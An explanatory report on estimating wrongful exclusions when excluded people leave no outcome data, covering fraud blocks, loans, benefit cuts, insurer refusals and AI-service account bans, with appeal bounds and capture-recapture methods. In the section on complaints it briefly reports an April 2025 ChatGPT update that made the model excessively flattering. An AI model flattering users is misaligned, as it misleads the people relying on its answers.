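# Measuring wrongful exclusions when the wrongly excluded disappear from the data

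## Why wrongly excluded people are missing from the data

Many organisations use automated systems to decide whom to turn away. Payment companies block card transactions that look fraudulent, banks refuse loans, benefit agencies stop payments, and online services ban accounts. Each of these is an exclusion, a decision that denies, blocks, removes or bans a person, request or transaction. An exclusion is wrongful if it should not have happened under the stated standard for such decisions. Statisticians call a wrongful exclusion a false positive, where "positive" means that the system flagged the case for exclusion.

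Any system that handles large numbers of people will exclude some of them wrongly. These wrongful exclusions are hard to count because each one tends to remove the evidence that it was a mistake.

Stripe, which processes online payments, scores each payment for fraud risk and blocks those that score too high. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes where the company's data on fraud come from. If the system lets through a payment made with a stolen card, the cardholder eventually notices the charge and disputes it. This may take two months, but it gives Stripe a record of the mistake. If the system instead blocks an honest customer, there is no charge to dispute. The customer tries another card, buys elsewhere or gives up, and Stripe records only a blocked payment, which looks the same as a blocked theft.

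Lending has the same gap, because banks never learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid (Liu, Raji and colleagues, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Such data have "selective labels". A label is the recorded outcome that a machine-learning model learns to predict, and in these data it exists only for people whom an earlier decision admitted. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant.

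Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, traces it to work from 1983. Doctors give the definitive test, called the reference standard, to only some patients, chosen partly by how ill they look, so accuracy figures from the tested patients can be wrong for patients in general. The term "reference standard" is also useful outside medicine for whatever test or review is treated as the truth when checking a decision.

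Let Y* be a person's true outcome, and let Z be 1 if the system admits the person and 0 if it excludes them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = Z × Y*. Y equals the true outcome for admitted people but is always zero for excluded people, which can mislead anyone who doesn't know how the data were produced. For example, refused loan applicants all appear not to have defaulted if 1 means "defaulted", and not to have repaid if 1 means "repaid". An analyst therefore needs Z as well as Y, and should treat the zeros of excluded people as missing values.

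### Which error rate answers which question

Suppose 100,000 people apply for something and 95,000 of them are eligible. The system excludes 5,700 people, 1,900 of whom were eligible.

| | Admitted | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 93,100 | 1,900 | 95,000 |
| Ineligible | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Total | 94,300 | 5,700 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the number of wrongful exclusions divided by the number of people who should have been admitted (1,900 / 95,000, or 2%). The wrongful share, which statisticians call the false discovery rate, is the number of wrongful exclusions divided by all exclusions (1,900 / 5,700, or 33%). A press office could truthfully publish either figure.

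The false positive rate tells an eligible person about to apply how likely they are to be turned away by mistake. The wrongful share matters to someone who has already been turned away, to a tribunal, or to a manager deciding whether to review each exclusion. The number of wrongful exclusions, 1,900, is useful for setting a compensation budget.

The operator has none of these three numbers. Even if it eventually discovers every wrong admission, its outcome data contain only the "Admitted" column, with its 1,200 mistakes, and a total of 5,700 exclusions. No exclusion is identified as wrongful, and the data would look the same whether all 5,700 were right or all were wrong, so they are consistent with any wrongful share from 0 to 100% and any false positive rate from 0 to 5.8%. The only errors the operator can see are wrong admissions, so a manager who responds only to visible errors will keep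 making the system stricter.

The two rates can lie very far apart when the thing the system looks for is rare. The wrongful share depends on the false positive rate, on the share of ineligible people the system catches, and on how many ineligible people there are:

wrongful share = (false positive rate × eligible) / (false positive rate × eligible + catch rate × ineligible)

The catch rate in the table is 3,800 / 5,000, or 76%. If 20,000 of the applicants were ineligible instead of 5,000, and the system stayed the same, the wrongful share would fall from 33% to under 10%. If only 1,000 were ineligible, it would rise to 72%.

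A fraud system can treat 99.9% of honest payments correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the payments it blocks. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering post about its fraud system, puts wrongful blocks at 0.1% of legitimate payments and fraud at around one payment in 1,000. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked honest payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, half of its blocks would fall on honest customers, and the share would be higher if it caught fewer. Stripe does not publish this share, and the estimate rests on two rounded numbers. If the true rate of fraud were two in 1,000, the share could be as low as a third.

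Official statistics can also leave out the excluded. The United States measures the accuracy of SNAP, its food-benefit programme, mainly by a payment error rate, which USDA (2026), the agriculture department, put at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. The rate combines overpayments and underpayments to households that received benefits, so it omits eligible households that got nothing. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, notes that a state that denied every application would have an error rate of zero. From 2027, the rate will help determine how much of the benefit bill each state must pay. States no longer earn the bonuses that once rewarded, among other things, making few errors in denials.

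### Three ways of disappearing

Evidence about a wrongful exclusion can be missing because the outcome never happens, because nobody looks for it, or because the excluded person does not know that anyone made a decision. The reason determines which estimation methods can work.

When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default to find. Similarly, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) observe in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* that when a court denies bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared. A reviewer can still check whether the lender or the court applied its own rules to correct information. But to learn about outcomes, someone has to admit a few people whom the system would have excluded, compare places or periods with and without the system, or use differences in leniency between decision-makers. A refused borrower's record with another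 lender may help, but that loan was on different terms.

Wrongly blocked payments are easier to measure than wrongly refused loans. Either the cardholder or somebody else tried to make the purchase, and that was already a fact before the system blocked it. The block only removes the usual signal, a dispute, and the company could still ask the cardholder. In a footnote to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) similarly distinguish between outcomes that exist for everyone but stay hidden and outcomes that exist only after acceptance. Their mathematics covers both, but the distinction matters for planning an audit because an auditor may be able to find the hidden outcomes.

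When an entitlement is cancelled, whether the person still qualified is usually a definite but hidden fact. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit, which in most cases requires the claimant to live in the UK. In 2024 it began a pilot that compared claims with airline passenger data to find people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Each claimant was either entitled or not on the day HMRC stopped the payments, and documents such as bank statements could show which. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, asked claimants for evidence of residence, and ended the claims of those who did not reply. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who still seemed to be working in the UK. In the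 rollout that began in August 2025, HMRC left that check until the end. The people it then flagged included Northern Ireland residents who had flown out from there and returned through Ireland over the land border.

In the pilot, 46% of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated turned out to be eligible or dropped out at the payroll check. In the rollout it was 59% of 23,794. The contrast is sharper for people who lost money. Because the pilot's payroll check came before any suspension, HMRC opened enquiries on 3,656 people, of whom 1,411, or 39%, proved eligible. In the rollout the check came afterwards, so most of the 14,156 people in the 59% had already lost their payments. (Counting everyone whom the payroll check removed as eligible is an assumption, though a reasonable one.)

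HMRC calculated that 61% of enquiries in the pilot had ended in a finding of ineligibility. It compared this favourably with the 50% in its other Child Benefit checks and took it as support for suspending payments at once. But 61% also means that about four in ten suspensions fell on eligible families. The National Audit Office lists what HMRC tracked during the pilot: claimants received from the Home Office, suspected fraud, losses prevented, and confirmed fraud as a percentage of cases opened. The list does not include a count of eligible people who had lost payments.

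The rollout figures exist because claimants and members of Parliament complained and HMRC went back to check. HMRC has since told a parliamentary committee that it reinstated and backdated the awards of people it found eligible, and that the exercise has become routine business. The count is still uncertain. People who never answered the letter are presumably counted as "confirmed ineligible", since the published breakdown has no separate line for them, and some of them may have been living in the UK all along. HMRC may also have passed some people who had moved abroad, because during the rollout it began accepting confirmation by telephone without documents. When people's eligibility can still be established after they are excluded, a reviewer can take a random sample of exclusions and determine whether each was correct, or match the excluded people to other records. Appeals also provide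 evidence, but only about people who appeal.

Some people never learn that there was a decision to contest. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that in fiscal year 2023, states sent no notice in 7% of the cases in which they denied, ended or suspended food benefits. These households may notice that no money has come without knowing that the state made a decision, let alone why. Appeals cannot measure errors among people who do not know they can appeal, but a random sample from the agency's own list of closed cases can, because it does not require the household to do anything.

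A sample from the agency's list can still miss wrongful exclusions, however, because the list records some of them as legitimate denials. FRAC describes applicants who cannot get through to a caseworker for the compulsory interview. The state records the reason as "failure to complete interview" and counts the case as a proper denial. Applicants who give up before submitting a form are not on the list at all. Researchers can still study this group by surveying people who ought to be receiving the benefit and by comparing places that run the process differently.

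### Deciding what counts as an error

None of these methods gives a usable number until someone defines wrongful exclusion. There are at least three possible definitions: the person was eligible under the rules, the organisation didn't follow the correct procedure, or the person would have done well if admitted. These definitions can give very different answers for the same decisions, so choosing one after seeing the results is unwise.

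In fiscal year 2023, 44.5% of denials, terminations and suspensions of food benefits contained at least one case or procedural error, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. An unclear or late notice was enough to count as an error. The decision itself was wrong in only 17% of all these actions.

People confuse procedural errors with wrongful exclusions. The procedural error rate for fiscal year 2024 was 43.81% nationally and above 50% in 14 states. FRAC concludes that in those 14 states more than half of eligible applicants and participants were wrongfully denied or cut off. The official definition does not support this. A procedural error can occur even when the household was ineligible, and the rate is a share of negative decisions, not of eligible people, most of whom may never have received a negative decision. The state table from USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental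 Nutrition Assistance Program* runs from 18.40% in Idaho to 82.30% in Georgia. Georgia's rate is good evidence that something is going wrong with how the state handles cases, but it does not measure how many eligible Georgians went without food benefits.

A procedural standard can also miss errors, since an applicant who could not reach a caseworker may have been eligible even though the procedure was correct on paper. For most purposes, eligibility under the rules is the better standard for benefits, with procedure reported alongside it because bad notices are harmful in themselves and make other errors harder to find.

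Lending, bail and fraud control raise a different difficulty because their decisions are based on risk. Suppose a lender accurately estimates each applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone whose chance is 30% or more. Of 1,000 refused applicants who each have a 30% chance of default, about 700 would have repaid. The wrongful share is therefore 70% if the standard is whether the applicant would have repaid, but zero under the lender's own rule. Liu and colleagues, writing about people who use a model's predictions to make decisions, point out that when outcomes are partly chance, a decision can be right on the information available and still look wrong afterwards. A fair judgment of the decision has to use what the decision-maker could know at the time.

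A refusal based on predicted risk is wrongful when the applicant's risk, given the information the lender had or should have had, was below the lender's limit. Establishing this requires outcomes from a group, not just one person who repaid. If the lender admits a few hundred people to whom its model gave a 30% chance of default, and only 5% default, the model was wrong about them and most refusals of similar applicants were mistakes. If about 30% default, the model was right, and refusing the roughly 70% who would have repaid is a drawback of the policy. The lender should report that drawback, which may be a good reason to change the policy, but not as an error rate.

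The choice of reference standard needs the same care. HMRC changed its eligibility test when it began to accept a telephone call in place of documents, and it attributes the higher share of eligible claimants in the rollout to this change. Some of the rise from 46% to 59% may therefore reflect the new test, but the published figures do not show how much.

### How retraining preserves the error

Operators usually retrain a model periodically on recent data. With selective labels, there is no reason to expect retraining to correct wrongful exclusions, because the new data contain no outcomes for the people the old model excluded.

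Manapat gives the example of a team that trains a fraud model at the end of 2013 on that year's payments and tests it on payments from October, leaving two months for disputes to arrive. The results look good, so the team starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. In January a business complains that the system is blocking customers that the business knows are good. The team cannot say how common this is. A year later it repeats the exercise with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and the test results are much worse. The main cause is that the first model has been blocking payments for a year, so the second has to learn from the payments that were left. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat does not think that explains so large a drop. In the abstract of another talk with the same title, Manapat adds that a model trained this way leans towards the kinds of fraud that the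 previous model missed. The good customers whom the first model blocked are also missing from the data, so the second model gets no examples that would correct the mistake.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the damage can be as large as the model allows. In its example, 10% of applicants have x = 1, 90% have x = −1, and all of them would repay. The model learns a single number θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and gives each applicant the score θ × x. The lender accepts applicants who score zero or more. With complete data the best fit is θ = 0, and everyone is accepted. If the lender instead starts with any θ above zero, it refuses everyone with x = −1 and sees repayments only from the other 10%. Because they all repay, the θ that best fits the data is B, the largest available. If B is 3, the retrained model predicts a 95%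 chance of repayment for the people the lender accepts and 5% for those it refuses. The model is right in every case the lender can check, but the lender is still wrongly refusing 90% of applicants, and retraining has lowered their predicted chance of repayment.

Such an example proves that an outcome is possible but gives little evidence about what usually happens. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a lending simulation built on credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Their proposed method came close to the solution that complete data would give, while a model retrained only on accepted applicants ended further away. Adding data from earlier rounds to that model made almost no difference. The proposed method relies on knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which a lender with a strict cut-off cannot learn from accepted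 applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

An operator might try to fill in the missing outcomes by recording each past exclusion as a bad outcome. The old decision is then treated as evidence that it was right, and a model trained on such records will learn to repeat it. Researchers are still studying what to use instead. Steging and Zbiegień, who warn of such feedback loops, compared five ways of treating denied cases in Pennsylvania bail data.

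Fairness checks can fail in the same way. One common test, equality of opportunity, asks whether qualified people in two groups have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose each group has 1,000 qualified applicants, and the system refuses 50 in one group and 300 in the other. The acceptance rates are 95% and 70%. But if the operator can identify qualified people only among those it accepted, it finds 950 in one group and 700 in the other. Since all of them were accepted, it calculates a rate of 100% for both groups and a gap of zero. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every possible system when it is measured on accepted people alone.

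The missing data also make it harder to judge the effects of loosening a system than of tightening it. If Stripe wanted to block payments above a score of 40 instead of 50, it could look up how payments between 40 and 50 had turned out, because it had let them through. To raise the limit to 70, it would need outcomes for payments between 50 and 70, which it lacked because it had blocked them.

### Why tests before launch do not settle the matter

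Operators often answer questions about wrongful exclusion with an accuracy figure from before launch. That figure may itself come from selective labels. Lenders, for example, test new models on past applicants whose repayment they know, and those are people an earlier process approved. Liu and colleagues report research finding that such tests systematically misstate a model's accuracy and fairness for the whole population of applicants. They add that many agencies buy systems that vendors developed for other populations or tasks, so the vendors' figures are a poor guide to how the systems will perform in their new setting.

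A trial on real cases is much better evidence, and HMRC had one. But an error rate depends on the whole procedure, including the staff, the letters and the data feed, and HMRC changed all of these between the pilot and the rollout. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC moved the payroll check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data covered absences over the past five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this last change and did not notice it until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claims that produced a match had stayed about the same.

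## What appeals and complaints can show

Complaints prompted HMRC to count the eligible families it had cut off. Many organisations publish how many people appealed against their decisions and how many of them won, and these counts are often the only public evidence of wrongful exclusion. The appeal rate, a, is the share of exclusions that people appeal, and the overturn rate, o, is the share of those appeals that succeed.

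### The range that appeals allow

Assume for now that the reviewers who decide appeals are always right. Wrongful exclusions that reach a reviewer then make up a × o of all exclusions. The remaining share, 1 − a, never reaches a reviewer. If u is the unknown proportion of wrongful exclusions in that unreviewed group, then

wrongful share = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the wrongful share lies between a × o and a × o + (1 − a). These bounds are the lowest and highest values the data allow without further assumptions. The gap between them is 1 − a, so only a higher appeal rate can narrow it. A change in the overturn rate moves both bounds by the same amount.

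Medicare Advantage shows how wide the range can be. These health plans are private alternatives to the US government's traditional Medicare programme, and many treatments require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve them before it will pay. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health-policy research group KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

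At least 9.3% of refusals were wrongful, because 11.5% were appealed and 80.7% of those were overturned. If the 88.5% that nobody appealed were all wrongful too, the share would be 97.8%. That puts the number of wrongful refusals between 380,000 and 4 million. The upper bound is below 100% only because insurers upheld about 91,000 refusals on appeal.

The lower bound is still useful. An insurer cannot dismiss 380,000 reversals by arguing that people with good cases are more likely to appeal, because the figure counts only refusals that were appealed. But the lower bound is a poor way to compare insurers. Patients of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals, which gives a lower bound of 0.8%. Patients of CVS Health appealed 19.9% of refusals. Every insurer in the analysis lost more than half of its appeals, so the lower bound for CVS is at least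 about 10%. Most of that difference comes from how often people appealed, and an insurer could reduce its lower bound by making appeals harder.

The overturn rate is no better for ranking services by their share of wrongful refusals. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded in fiscal year 2022, against 26.3% of appeals over ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5% of equipment refusals and 19.6% of ambulance refusals, so the lower bounds on the wrongful share are 1.0% for equipment and 5.2% for ambulances. The upper bounds are both above 85%, so the data don't show which service had the larger wrongful share.

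Some official rules produce overturn rates without the counts needed for even a lower bound. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the first year of a rule that makes insurers publish these rates on their websites. In 2025, the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Because the rule requires percentages but not counts of appeals, an insurer that reports 0% does not have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none. In 2026, the government proposed a rule that would require the counts.

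The 67% covers only standard, non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by each plan's enrolment, so it is not evidence of an improvement on the previous year's 80.7%.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate of 80.7% applies only to the refusals that people chose to appeal. It would mean that insurers are wrong four times out of five only if those refusals were typical of all refusals.

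Suppose a system excludes 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly excluded and 5% of the rightly excluded appeal, reviewers see 60 valid appeals and 40 invalid ones, and the overturn rate is 60%. If instead 5% of the wrongly excluded and 10% of the rightly excluded appeal, reviewers see 10 valid appeals and 80 invalid ones, and the overturn rate is 11%, even though 20% of the exclusions are wrongful in both cases.

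The overturn rate on appeal could plausibly be higher or lower than the share of all exclusions that were wrongful. A doctor with limited time will probably appeal the refusals that look easiest to reverse, which pushes the overturn rate above the wrongful share. Someone who runs hundreds of fraudulent accounts may routinely appeal every ban, while an honest customer goes to a competitor instead, which pushes the overturn rate below the wrongful share.

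An analyst who is willing to guess how strong the selection is can correct for it. Let k be the appeal rate of wrongly excluded people divided by the appeal rate of rightly excluded people. Then

o / (1 − o) = k × W / (1 − W)

where W is the wrongful share. For Medicare Advantage, o / (1 − o) is 0.807 / 0.193, or 4.18. If wrongly refused patients are five times as likely to appeal, W / (1 − W) is 4.18 / 5, or 0.84, and W is 46%. The table gives the result for other values of k, and for the account bans of the AI company Anthropic, whose overturn rate in the first half of 2026 was 10.6%.

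| How often the wrongly excluded appeal, compared with the rightly excluded (k) | Wrongful share, Medicare Advantage 2024 | Wrongful share, Anthropic bans, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 89% | 19% |
| Equally often | 81% | 11% |
| Twice as often | 68% | 5.6% |
| Five times as often | 46% | 2.3% |
| Ten times as often | 29% | 1.2% |

For Medicare Advantage, k cannot be above about 41, the value at which every wrongly refused patient has appealed and the estimate equals the lower bound of 9.3%. Appeal records alone give no way to choose a row. An analyst who publishes a single figure from them has still chosen one, usually the second, perhaps unknowingly.

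Changes in appeal rates over time offer weak evidence about how many wrongful refusals go unappealed. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year. If nearly everyone with a good case had already been appealing in 2019, the additional appeals should have failed more often and lowered the success rate. The rate stayed high, which suggests that many people with good cases had not been appealing. But enrolment grew from 22 million to 33 million over the same period and insurers changed their rules, so the refusals in 2024 may have differed from those in 2019.

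### What a successful appeal proves

The bounds depend on reviewers being right, but reviewers often work for the organisation that made the original decision. In Medicare Advantage, for example, the insurer decides the first appeal. If reviewers sometimes confirm wrongful exclusions but never reverse correct ones, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound rises to 100% because any confirmed exclusion could be wrongful. If their only mistake is to reverse some correct exclusions, the upper bound still holds, but the lower bound may be too high.

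Reviewers also respond to incentives. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or the marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. Part of the gap between Medicare Advantage's 67% and the 43% to 47% elsewhere may come from that more careful review rather than from any difference in the original decisions.

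An appeal can also succeed because the applicant sent in something new. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Such a refusal was wrongful if the standard is whether the patient qualified for the treatment, but not if the standard is what the insurer could have known, unless the insurer should have asked for the missing document. If half of the successful appeals in 2024 rested on new documents, the lower bound under this second standard would be 4.6% instead of 9.3%. The true proportion is unknown. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, asks insurers for a reason, such as a clerical error or new evidence, when they reopen a closed case, but its *CY2024 Part C Technical Specifications* requires only the numbers of ordinary appeals and their results.

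When an insurer approves five of ten requested therapy sessions, the decision is "partially favorable" and KFF counts it as a refusal. A partial reversal on appeal counts as an overturned refusal. The total excludes withdrawn and dismissed appeals, so a patient whose appeal the insurer dismissed as invalid looks the same in the figures as one who never appealed.

Timing causes a further mismatch, because insurers report the appeals they decided during the year, "regardless of when the request was received". Some appeals in the 2024 figures must therefore concern refusals from 2023, and some refusals from late 2024 were appealed in 2025. This matters little when the numbers are stable, because cases carried over from the previous year roughly replace those carried into the next. It can matter a great deal when the number of exclusions changes quickly.

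### Reading Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, bans accounts that it believes have broken its rules. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Earlier figures come from the January 2026 edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rates and bounds in the table follow from those counts.

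| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Bounds on the wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% to 96.9% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% to 95.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% to 96.5% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% to 96.9% |

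Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose 25-fold, so the overturn rate tripled. A larger share of its bans may have been mistaken because it expanded enforcement so quickly. The rate could also have risen because reviewers became more thorough or more lenient, or because honest users became more likely to appeal and rule-breakers less likely.

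The kinds of ban may have changed as well. In August 2025, Anthropic described its bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which governs what people may do with Claude. The January 2026 edition also listed violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported countries. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* also lists use by under-18s as a reason for a ban. An adult mistaken for a child can prove their age with an identity document, but a dispute over whether someone's prompts were harmful is harder to win. More age-related bans would therefore raise the overturn rate even if the share of wrongful bans had stayed the same. The simplest way to test this explanation would be to break down the figures by reason, which Anthropic does not do.

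Some of the 42,000 successful appeals may concern bans from 2025. If all of them did, they would amount to 2.9% of the bans in the second half of 2025 and provide no evidence about bans in 2026. Combining the four periods reduces this timing problem, since appeals and bans can then be mismatched only at the start and end of the two years. Over that time, Anthropic overturned 46,200 of 14.6 million bans, which gives a lower bound of 0.32% on the share of bans that were wrongful.

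Some appeals may also have been undecided at the end of the period. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the help page for banned users, warns that replies are taking longer than normal, and Anthropic does not say how many appeals it had decided by the end of June. If 100,000 were still undecided, the overturn rate among decided appeals was 14%, not 10.6%, and the upper bound on the wrongful share rises from 96.9% to 97.8%. A company can avoid both problems by following all the bans from a given month until their appeals are closed.

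### Who does not complain

People who receive no notice, like some of the households refused food benefits, rarely appeal. Users of online services may also receive no notice. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* has separate instructions for people who have lost access to its AI services without receiving an email about it. Those who follow the instructions will appear in the appeal figures, but someone who mistakes the lost access for a technical fault may not.

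A notice without a specific reason is not much more help. The reasons listed on Anthropic's help page are repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. A user who knows only that one of these applies cannot tell whether to send proof of address or an explanation of past prompts.

The appeal procedure itself takes time. Banned Claude users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which excludes anyone who has lost the password or the email address. OpenAI asks for a user ID, an organisation ID and details of any relevant unauthorised charges. KFF describes health-insurance appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors. A patient who needs treatment this week may pay for it or go without, and then has less reason to pursue the appeal.

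Giving up is reasonable for many people. If getting an account back is worth $50 to someone who thinks the chance of success is one in ten, an appeal is worth $5 to them on average, and few people will fill in forms and wait weeks for that. Wrongful exclusions that harm each person only a little are therefore likely to produce few appeals even when they are very common. A low published overturn rate may reduce appeals further by convincing honest users that appealing is pointless.

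Some of these people complain outside the formal process, but those complaints are also a selective sample. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples on social media, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. The fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. An undramatic fault that affects a small group would be much less likely to spread. The paper proposes permanent channels for reporting problems with an AI system, but treats who reports, and why, as an unsolved question. It suggests, among other things, a report button inside the product, which would work for bad answers but not for bans, because banned users can no longer see it.

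### Estimating how many people are on no list

When two organisations keep separate lists of wrongly excluded people, researchers can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many more are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Capture-Recapture Basics* (Roos, 2026) traces the simplest version to C.G.J. Petersen in 1896 and Frederick Lincoln in 1930.

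Suppose a benefit agency has a list of 400 people whose appeals succeeded, and an advice charity has a list of 300 people whom it found to be wrongly excluded. Sixty names are on both. The agency's list therefore contains 60 of the charity's 300 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all wrongly excluded people, there must be 400 / 0.2, or 2,000 of them. The general formula is

total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

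The two lists together contain 640 different people, so the estimate implies that another 1,360 are on neither.

A small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. The Chapman estimator, a common adjustment for small samples, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 1,978, with a usual 95% confidence interval of about 1,570 to 2,380. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* reports that even this estimator may be biased in small samples and recommends a form of repeated resampling for the interval. Clerical errors can matter as much as chance. If misspelt names hide ten of the 60 matches, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,400.

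The confidence interval also depends on the assumption that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other, which is unlikely here. If the charity helps its clients to appeal, or if confident people are more likely to contact both organisations, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. An analyst can test how much this matters by multiplying the 1,360 unseen people by an assumed odds ratio, which measures how strongly the lists are linked, with 1 meaning no link. With a ratio of 2, there are 2,720 unseen people and the total becomes 3,360. With a ratio of 3, the total is 4,720. Studies of similar lists may suggest a sensible range for the ratio, but an analyst cannot estimate it from these two lists alone.

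With three or more lists, an analyst can model some of the links between them, but has to choose which model to use. Wesson et al. (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, simulated five patterns of dependence among three lists and warned that the wrong model can produce incorrect and even implausible totals.

Capture-recapture estimates how many wrongly excluded people might have complained, which can be far below the total number wrongly excluded. Adding more lists does not help count people who could not appear on any of them. Suppose that 2,000 wrongly excluded people know about the decision, and that each has a 20% chance of being on the agency's list and a 15% chance of being on the charity's. On average this produces lists of 400 and 300 with an overlap of 60, as before. Now add 3,000 wrongly excluded people who never received a notice and have no chance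 of being on either list. The lists do not change and the estimate is still 2,000, but the true number is 5,000.

Both lists also have to contain only confirmed wrongful exclusions. Matching two lists of unverified complaints would estimate how many people might complain, including those the system was right to exclude.

### Using duplicate reports to measure silence

City governments have a similar problem with fallen trees and potholes. A district that sends in few reports may have few problems or residents who seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeated reports of the same problem to tell these apart without inspecting the streets. The first report proves the problem exists, and the number that follow shows how readily people in that area report such things.

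The method assumes that reports of an existing problem arrive randomly at a constant average rate, λ. The analyst starts counting just after the first report and stops when the city inspects or fixes the problem, or after a fixed period if that comes sooner. The estimate of λ is the number of later reports divided by the total time spent counting. The average delay between a problem's appearance and its first report is 1/λ.

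Suppose two districts each report 200 fallen branches, and each branch stays in place for ten days after the first report, giving 2,000 days in which to count further reports in each district. The first district sends 400 further reports, so the reporting rate λ is 0.2 a day and the average delay is five days. The second sends 100, so λ is 0.05 a day and the average delay is 20 days. If a branch that nobody reports also disappears after ten days, the chance that it goes unreported is e^(−10λ), which is 14% in the first district and 61% in the second. The first district therefore had about 231 fallen branches and the second about 508, although each reported 200.

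Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020, mostly through the city's 311 line. They estimated that a dangerous tree goes unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, and that root damage to pavements and sewers goes unreported for 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and more college graduates, even for similar problems. They checked their estimates against storm damage, the timing of which is roughly known.

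Later users of this correction need to check its direction. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which builds on this work to adjust New York complaint counts, calculates the probability that a resident reports a problem as one minus the share of reports that are duplicates. Under that formula, reporting is perfect in a district with no duplicates and worsens as the share of duplicates rises, which is the reverse of the relationship that Liu and colleagues rely on.

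The method needs several people to notice the same event independently. Liu and colleagues write that it suits public problems such as fallen trees but does not easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. Most wrongful exclusions are private in this sense. For example, bystanders won't report that a company has banned one person's account.

Counting complaints may still be useful for faults that affect many people at once, such as HMRC's failure to see return journeys over the Irish land border. If an operator treats such a fault as a single event, each affected person who complains is an independent witness to it, and the operator can use the gaps between complaints to estimate how long similar faults are likely to stay hidden. The count has to stop once newspapers cover the story, because people are then responding to the coverage and to one another. The result would be a rate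 for faults of that kind, not the number of people each fault had excluded.

### Testing whether one group is hit harder

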